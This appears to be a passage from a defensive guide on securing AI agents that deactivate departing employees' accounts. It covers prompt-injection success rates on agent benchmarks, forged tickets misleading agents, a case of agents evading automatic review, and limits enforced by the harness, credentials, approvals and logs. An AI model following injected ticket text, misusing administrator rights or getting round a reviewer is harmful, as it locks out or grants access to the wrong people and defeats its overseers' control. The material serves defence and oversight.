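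Gray Swan also has a benchmark built from a public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its current version contains 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. Given 15 tries, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. The rate for most of the other models was between 24% and 53%. These results cover coding and other tools as well as screens. Fable 5.1 was weakest on screen tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

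OpenAI's published rates are for indirect attacks in general. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so 2.87% succeeded. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. Neither indirect rate is comparable with Anthropic's, because the attacks and tasks differ, and neither is the probability of a breach in a working company.

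### How the results have moved

Many attacks on screen agents worked in 2025. *RedTeamCUA*, a benchmark by Liao, Jones and colleagues, placed hostile instructions on websites and tested whether agents would do harm on the computer they were using. Across 864 test cases, the attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% of the time against OpenAI's Operator.

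Progress since then has been large but uneven. VentureBeat reported February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a screen-based system. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and after 200 attempts the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These breach rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the results probably came from an earlier run of the Shade test. By September, 200 attempts breached only two scenarios with Fable 5.1.

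A newer model can still be less safe than an older one. In the browser test without safeguards, 0.28% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, a lower rate than against the later Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but refused malicious requests less often than the other models it evaluated. A company should check both injection and refusal results before it changes models.

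### What a low rate means for a patient attacker

Small chances add up over repeated attacks, as they do over repeated removals. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 0.7% chance of at least one success in ten attempts at Fable 5.1's rate of two in 2,800, 13% in 200 attempts and 51% in 1,000.

Real prompt-injection attempts aren't independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so attacks must almost always fail in some situations and succeed within a few attempts in others.

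Opus 5's results on the screen show the same pattern. All five successful attacks came in one scenario, where 2.5% of attempts succeeded, and every attempt failed in the other 13. A company can't tell from the 0.18% average whether its ticket queue resembles the weak scenario, where an attacker would have an even chance of success after 28 tickets, or one of the others, where 200 tickets might achieve nothing.

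Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 10,000 companies used similar agents and each received one hostile ticket with a 0.07% chance of success, the attacker could expect about seven successes, and no company would see more than one suspicious ticket. Public contests give a sense of how many attempts people can make. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, with 157,308 breaches (2.8%). That total includes attempts by users to get forbidden answers as well as injections. Only 1,179 of the participants breached anything, so skill evidently matters as well as persistence.

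Failed attempts carry a risk for the attacker, however. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the company notices each failure with probability *d* and then blocks the sender. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *d*)

If the company notices one failure in 20, an attacker with a 0.07% success rate has a 1.4% chance of ever succeeding. In Opus 5's weak scenario, the chance would be 34%. If nobody looks at failures, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds in both cases. Probes may therefore be useful even when they don't stop more attacks, as long as somebody reads what they flag.

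### Can training and filters solve it?

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder reported in July that Opus 5 with its safeguards had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and asked whether Anthropic had solved injection in browsers. Developers can now produce attacks faster than people can write them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. OpenAI uses the weaknesses the attacker finds to make later models more robust. It built the model partly because its latest models had already mastered the common tests.

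Sceptics doubt that defences that stop known attacks will also stop new ones. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it.

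Schneier's statement predates most of the progress, but later results support part of the argument. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 tries rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The increase was larger in a coding test, where Shade at first succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning on. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Probes reduced this to 18.21%, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario.

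Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast, because it practised on the same scenarios it attacked. That is fair, but it also means that the low rates on the screen tests may partly reflect the limits of the attacker used there. Nobody knows how an equally improved attacker would do on those tests. *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, another security vendor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long business tasks.

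When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the coding test of Fable 5.1, the stronger attacker succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the screen test, Opus 4.8 answered 10% of requests and accounted for one of the two successful attacks. A company that selects a model for its resistance to injection should find out which model answers blocked requests.

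Part of the disagreement is about what counts as solved. Spam filters are worth having even though they miss some messages, because one more advertisement does little harm, but one new administrator account can expose everything in an application. A failure rate that would be excellent for accidental errors is also less reassuring when an attacker can choose the input and keep trying. For agents that manage accounts, the sceptics have the better argument for now. Training and filters are worth using because they make successful attacks rarer, but a company shouldn't give an agent any power if it couldn't tolerate that power being misused.

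Permissions also have limits, most clearly in the attack through Dana's ticket. If the agent's login can't assign roles or reactivate users, the agent can't use it to grant or restore access, whatever instructions it reads. But a removal agent must be able to deactivate people, so a forged notice about Helen Marsh could still lock her out. Permissions also can't make an agent deactivate an account when text in a ticket has misled it into leaving that account alone.

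## Credentials, permissions, approvals and logs for the agent

An agent must sign in to the contracts application before it can deactivate anyone. The account it uses determines which changes it can make and whose name appears beside them in the application's log.

### Whose login the agent uses

Suppose Omar Haddad is the application's only remaining administrator. The company could give the agent Omar's login, the shared "admin" password, or an account that only the agent uses.

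| Login | Name in the log | After a wrong change | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's | Omar Haddad | Omar or the agent could have made it | Change Omar's password, which also interrupts Omar |
| Shared "admin" | admin | Anyone who knows the password could have made it | Change the password and tell everyone else who uses it |
| The agent's own | Removal agent | The agent made it, or someone stole its credentials | Disable one account |

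Lending the agent Omar's login is the quickest option, but the log then records both of their actions under Omar's name. Omar could be blamed if the agent deactivates the Dana in Legal by mistake, and he could blame the agent if he locks out a colleague out of spite. When Omar leaves, the company has to stop the agent or keep a former employee's administrator account open for it.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the American standards agency, reports that people have quickly made a habit of giving agents their personal and work logins. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, similarly argued in a 2025 white paper that an agent should act on a person's behalf while remaining identifiable as a separate party.

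Many companies haven't got that far. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* cites a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes API tools. About three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other programs, and about four in ten hadn't decided how agent credentials should work. Those agents called APIs, but it is just as easy to give a person's login to an agent that works through the screen.

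Identity vendors now sell ways to manage agents' accounts. Okta's *Manage AI agents* describes an early-access service in which an administrator registers each agent as a non-human identity and assigns it a human owner, who is responsible for its use. Okta can also store passwords for the agent and give it access for a limited time. For a disconnected application, Okta can control when the agent gets the password, but it can't restrict what the agent does on the application's own pages after signing in.

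### Passwords, codes and short sessions

Many applications require a second factor, often a six-digit code from a phone. The application and the phone store the same secret, and each combines it with the current time to produce the code. An agent has no phone, so the company could exempt its account from the second factor, but then only a password would protect an administrator account. The company could instead store the secret in the harness, which would generate the codes. The agent could then work unattended, but anyone who broke into the harness would get both factors. Or a person could enter each code, which is practical for two leavers a week but not for 25.

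The model never needs to see the password. It can trigger a sign-in, and the harness can fetch the password from a vault, type it into the form and send the next screenshot only after the form is gone. Text in a ticket then can't make the model reveal the password, because the password isn't in its history. The harness must check the page's address before typing the password, or it could enter it on a fake sign-in page.

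NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and that an agent may use forgotten credentials to gain more rights. The shared "admin" password therefore shouldn't appear in any document the agent can open. NIST also warns about agents that ask their users for passwords during a task.

Hiding the password doesn't protect a session already open. The agent, or someone who copies its session token, can use every page the account can reach. It is safer to have the harness sign in for each removal, sign out afterwards and discard the browser's stored data. At five minutes each, 600 removals a year would keep the agent signed in for 50 hours, or 0.6% of the year. The company should test whether signing out ends the session, as it would test this for a leaver. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting such tokens from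 misuse.

### Removing the agent's own access

The contracts application is disconnected, so if the company ends its contract with the agent's supplier, the identity provider can't disable the agent's account there, just as it couldn't disable Dana's. An agent that serves six disconnected applications leaves six such accounts behind, probably all with administrator rights.

Blocking the agent's access to the vault stops the harness from signing in again, but it doesn't cancel the passwords, so anyone who has copied one can still use it. To shut the agent out completely, someone has to stop the harness, disable the agent's account in every application and end any open sessions. A person should do this, because an agent that disables its own account can't check the result. The company should rehearse these steps before it needs to do them in a hurry.

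NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already covers most of this without mentioning AI. Its personnel-termination control, PS-4, requires an organisation to disable a leaver's access within a period it sets and to revoke their credentials. Its account-management control, AC-2, requires someone to be responsible for accounts and requires a process for changing shared passwords when someone leaves the group. A company can apply the same rules to an agent by treating its retirement as a departure. The company should also name a new owner whenever the agent's owner leaves.

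Official guidance specific to agents is less advanced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE has summarized the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still inviting more, so a finished practice guide may not appear soon.

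Such a guide will be hardest to apply to disconnected applications. Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM to create and revoke agents' identities and OAuth to limit their rights, but an old accounting program supports neither. The principles still apply, though the company has to enforce them some other way.

### When the only role is administrator

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs. A removal agent needs to view users, deactivate them, end their sessions and transfer their work. It doesn't need to create users, assign roles, reset passwords or delete anything.

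Many applications can't make this distinction. If the contracts application has only two roles, "user" and "administrator", an agent that can deactivate Dana's account can also create an administrator account for a stranger. Larger systems can bundle rights too. Microsoft's Entra has separate permissions for creating, disabling, enabling and deleting users, but its ready-made User Administrator role includes all four. A company using Entra can choose a narrower set of permissions instead.

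Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. This is a serious problem for a general office assistant, but less so here, because removing access uses the same few pages every time. The company knows exactly which rights the agent needs, but has no way to grant only those.

Granting administrator rights for half an hour at a time would reduce the risk, and Okta and its competitors promote this for the systems they can reach. In a disconnected application, Omar would have to grant the role by hand and remove it afterwards. For a single leaver, Omar could deactivate the account in about as many clicks. Temporary rights make more sense when the agent has a batch of accounts to deactivate.

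### Limits outside the application

Since every click passes through the harness, the harness can refuse some of them even if the application would allow them. Useful limits include:

- **Pages.** The agent can open the user list, individual records and the transfer page, but not the pages for new users, roles, API keys or settings.
- **Actions.** It can press "Deactivate" and "Sign out of all devices", but not "Delete", "Reactivate" or "Reset password".
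- **Protected accounts.** It can't change the last working administrator, the emergency login or its own account, whatever the request says.
- **Volume.** It can deactivate only a few accounts before it has to stop.

An hourly cap on deactivations can still let the agent deactivate every account over a weekend. The application has 312 accounts and 100 leavers a year. With a cap of five an hour, if the agent starts on the wrong list at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it has 64 hours, enough for 320 deactivations. The agent should instead stop at the fifth account and stay stopped until a person has checked its work. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Amanda Walker described agents as an insider risk that operates at machine speed, which this example illustrates.

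Some applications make the other limits hard to enforce. A web application may show every administration page at the same address, so a list of permitted addresses can't allow some pages and block others. If an old desktop program provides only pixels, the harness has to identify the button the agent is about to press from the image, and may get it wrong. If the agent can write code, it can send requests straight to the server without clicking anything, so the harness has to inspect those requests or prevent the agent from running code.

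Ordinary software with fixed rules should enforce these limits, so that hostile text can't override them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists this kind of fixed enforcement layer, narrow credentials, and human oversight that varies with risk among the most common requests that organisations made to NIST.

### Rules that depend on the request

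A fixed list of permitted buttons that lets the agent click "Deactivate" on Dana's record, as it should, also lets it click "Deactivate" on Helen Marsh's, which would be a mistake. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system whose rules take account of what the user asked for.

CSAgent treats each thing an agent can do in an application as a function, whether through an API, a command or a button. It classes each function as normal, conditional or dangerous. Normal functions always run, and dangerous ones need the user's explicit permission. A conditional function has a separate set of rules for each purpose a user might have. For example, an agent clearing temporary files may delete only old files in temporary folders. An agent deleting one particular file may delete it only if the user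 named it and the system doesn't depend on it.

If *P*(*f*, *i*) is the set of rules for function *f* and purpose *i*, and *c* is the current context, then CSAgent allows a conditional function only when

*r*(*c*) is true for every rule *r* in *P*(*f*, *i*)

The context includes the user's request, the state of the system, the details of the proposed action and what the agent has already done. For Dana's removal, a company could set rules that the record number on the page must match the one in the approved request, the account must not be protected, and Dana's leaving time must have passed. If the action breaks a rule, CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent what was wrong.

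Developers can write the rules by hand, or a model can draft them in advance from an application's documentation. Programs with screens rarely have suitable documentation, so CSAgent uses their source code to determine what each button does. While the agent works, CSAgent matches the position of a click to an element on the screen and looks up the rules for that element. A model identifies the purpose of the user's request once per task.

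Other systems have a model write new rules during each task. Gong and colleagues found that such rules vary even at the setting meant to give the most consistent answers. When a model wrote rules for the same function several times at that setting, their average similarity was about 0.76, where 1 means identical. Rules written in advance stay the same, so people can review and correct them.

The researchers compared CSAgent with an agent that had no protection and one that wrote its rules during the task. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against each.

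| Test | How the agent acted | No protection | Rules written during the task | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | API | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench | Command line | Not given | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld | Screen | Not given | 5.09% | 1.21% |

Gong and colleagues summarise this as stopping 99.36% of attacks, using a geometric mean, which gives more weight to the lowest rate. An ordinary average gives 98.9%. Only AgentDojo used real prompt injections. The other two tests paired a user's request with a mismatched action and checked whether CSAgent blocked it. After the researchers revised the rules once, CSAgent blocked every attack in those two tests, but a fair test of the revised rules would need new attacks.

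Protection also stopped some legitimate work. CSAgent reduced task completion by 9.33% on average, and by less than 5% on the command-line and screen tests. During AgentDojo's attacks, agents completed 53.75% of their original tasks without protection and 35.48% with CSAgent. In a simulated Slack workspace, completion fell from 64.76% to 18.10%. CSAgent treated email and web pages as untrusted and stopped to ask when an action depended on them. The researchers counted each stop as a failure. A company that treats its ticket queue as untrusted should expect many such questions.

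The reported average delay is 6.83%. This can't be a simple average of the three tests, because the 48.46% delay on AgentDojo alone would bring that average to at least 16%. The delay on the screen test was below 5%, since screen tasks take so long that one extra model call adds little to the total time.

The paper proves that CSAgent never allows an unsafe action if the rules are complete and correct, but Gong and colleagues concede that this assumption is unrealistic. They also assume that the user's request is honest, so a forged notice that Helen Marsh has left would satisfy the rules unless the company checked it elsewhere.

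The main obstacle to using CSAgent with disconnected applications is getting their source code. Its screen tests used Android apps whose code is public, and a vendor is unlikely to share a payroll system's code. But those apps each needed about 150 sets of rules because the agent could use the whole app. A removal agent uses perhaps five or six buttons, so an administrator could write its rules by hand and have the harness refuse everything else, which may be the most practical idea to take from CSAgent.

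### What an approver needs to see

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive action so that no single person or program can both request it and carry it out. In Dana's case, the purchasing manager makes the request, the personnel department confirms the departure, and the agent removes the access. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the ticket, the personnel record or the approval, and a second copy of the same model isn't an independent approver.

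An approver can't judge a prompt that reads "Allow the agent to click Confirm?" A useful prompt would show:

- the person, with employee number, department and record number
- the application
- the action and its effect, such as "Deactivate: ends sign-in and keeps contract history"
- whether the company can reverse it, how, and until when
- who made the request and whether the personnel system agrees

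The harness should take the details in the approval prompt from the application and the original request. If the agent wrote the prompt, hostile text could make it describe a harmful change as a routine one. The approval should cover only that action on that record and expire within minutes. Otherwise, the agent could get permission for record 4127 and use it on record 4218.

### How carefully people read prompts

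People often approve things without reading them. In a 2012 study of Android users, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed an app. A 2013 study of browsers by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that people continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Whether people pay attention therefore seems to depend partly on a warning's design and frequency.

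There is less direct evidence about agents. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents use Operator and Manus for tasks such as planning a holiday. One of the main problems was the overwhelming amount of communication from the agents. The study didn't measure how often people approved a mistake. NIST compares repeated approvals to an attack in which a criminal sends someone sign-in requests until the person accepts one to make them stop. In its September announcement, Okta (2026) also complains of rubber-stamped approvals, though it sells a product meant to reduce them.

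A person approving a removal agent's actions would rarely have an error to catch. At the error rate in the earlier cost example, 1.2 of 600 removals a year would be on the wrong account. If the agent asks for approval at each of seven steps, the approver sees 4,200 prompts a year, or 3,500 for every wrong account. Asking once per removal is better because it lowers that to 500, but the approver would still see long runs of correct requests.

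It is usually better to approve the whole plan once, with a new prompt only if the agent needs to depart from it. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" of this kind as a way to reduce fatigue.

The company can also measure how closely the approver reads requests by adding deliberate mistakes. If it adds 20 wrong requests for realistic dummy accounts to the year's 600, about one prompt in 29 will contain an error. An approver who expects to find errors is likely to read more carefully. If the approver rejects only 12 of the 20, the company knows that the approver catches roughly 60% of errors like these and that it shouldn't rely on approval alone.

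### Automatic review

Automatic review of an agent's actions avoids the problem of human reviewers getting bored. OpenAI built an automatic review that can deny an agent's actions and tested it on computer-use safety tasks that OpenAI had chosen to provoke misbehaviour.

| Model | Bad outcomes without review | Bad outcomes with review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

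Review prevented about 80% of bad outcomes with Sol, the older model, but only a quarter with Astra, the newer one. This is most likely because Astra already avoids the obvious mistakes, and those that remain are harder for a reviewer to recognise. Choosing the better model also helped more than adding review, since Astra without review had fewer bad outcomes than Sol with it.

These figures are better than those from Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test, where a second model barely reduced unsafe completions. The tasks, models and review methods all differed, so a company can't assume it will get OpenAI's result with its own reviewer. OpenAI also doesn't give the share of harmless actions that its review blocked, which matters because a wrongly blocked removal can leave someone with access over a weekend.

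Review works only if the agent accepts a denial. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around one, even when OpenAI deliberately made the review possible to evade and the task impossible to complete any other way. On OpenAI's benchmark for such behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0.29%. A company should still keep the reviewer's settings where the agent's login can't reach them.

### Telling the agent's actions from a person's

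Suppose the contracts application's log records that the agent's account reactivated Dana's at 02:14 on Saturday. An administrator can't tell from that entry alone who did it. Enterprise Security Tech, describing guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, notes that a compromised agent's actions can look legitimate in an audit log.

An investigator needs to compare the application's log with the harness's own record of screenshots and clicks, and with the approved requests.

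| Harness record at 02:14 | Approved request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A matching click | Yes | The agent did what someone asked |
| A matching click | No | The agent made a mistake or followed hostile text |
| No open session | No | Someone else used the agent's password or session token |

The last row is the reason to give the agent its own account. A change with no matching click is then evidence that someone has stolen the agent's password, whereas under Omar's login it might only mean that Omar made the change himself. The vault's log can also show when the harness fetched the password, and the application may record the network address the change came from.

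If there is a matching click but no request, the screenshots from the preceding minutes may contain the text that misled the agent. The model's explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

The records also have to show what a person wanted separately from what the agent did. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for this distinction and for a record of each agent's authority. When an agent removes access, the company can attach the request number, the approver's name and the limits in force to every action in the harness's log.

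An agent or an intruder with enough rights could alter the log afterwards. The company should therefore send a copy to a system that neither the agent nor its administrators can edit. It can also link the entries so that changes become visible. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a code *h*ᵢ, computed from the entry and the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. Someone who altered Friday's entry would have to recompute every later code, and the results wouldn't match the copy stored elsewhere. This protects a log only after the harness has written it, so it can't reveal an action the harness never recorded. Screenshots also need protection because they contain personal data about everyone on the page.

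### From reading to deleting

A company can give an agent this authority in stages, starting with read-only tasks and adding powers as the agent's results justify them.

| Level | What the agent may do | Before it acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | Read user lists and flag leavers who still have accounts | The harness blocks every button that changes data | A person checks a sample against the application |
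| 2. Prepare | Find the account and draft the change | A person compares the identifiers and makes the change | The agent reads the record back |
| 3. Suspend with approval | Block sign-in and end sessions | A person approves each leaver's plan | A separate check reads the record that day and the next |
| 4. Suspend alone | The same, without waiting for approval | The personnel system confirms the departure, and the cap and protected list apply | A person reviews every change the next working day |
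| 5. Transfer and deactivate | Move the leaver's work, remove roles and close the account | The new owner and an administrator both approve | Someone compares the items moved, all roles and the number of active users |
| 6. Delete | Prepare a deletion for a person to complete | Two people approve, after a waiting period and a check for legal holds | Someone confirms what remains and keeps the evidence |

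Some companies can't tell whether former employees still have access. A Level 1 agent, which only reads, could check every week. If the application has no read-only role, the agent still needs an administrator's login, and only the block in the harness keeps it from making changes.

Whether to move from level 3 to level 4 depends on how well the agent has performed. The dummy-account tests show how often it succeeds, and the deliberate mistakes show how much protection the company would lose by no longer requiring approval. After a hostile dismissal, a company might reasonably allow level 4 sooner.

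Level 6 can stay with people indefinitely, because once an account is suspended and its sessions have ended, waiting a month to delete it does no harm. No level should allow the agent to create accounts, assign roles or change its own limits, because a removal never requires these actions. If the vendor redesigns its pages or the company changes the model, the agent should return to level 2 until it passes the dummy-account tests again.
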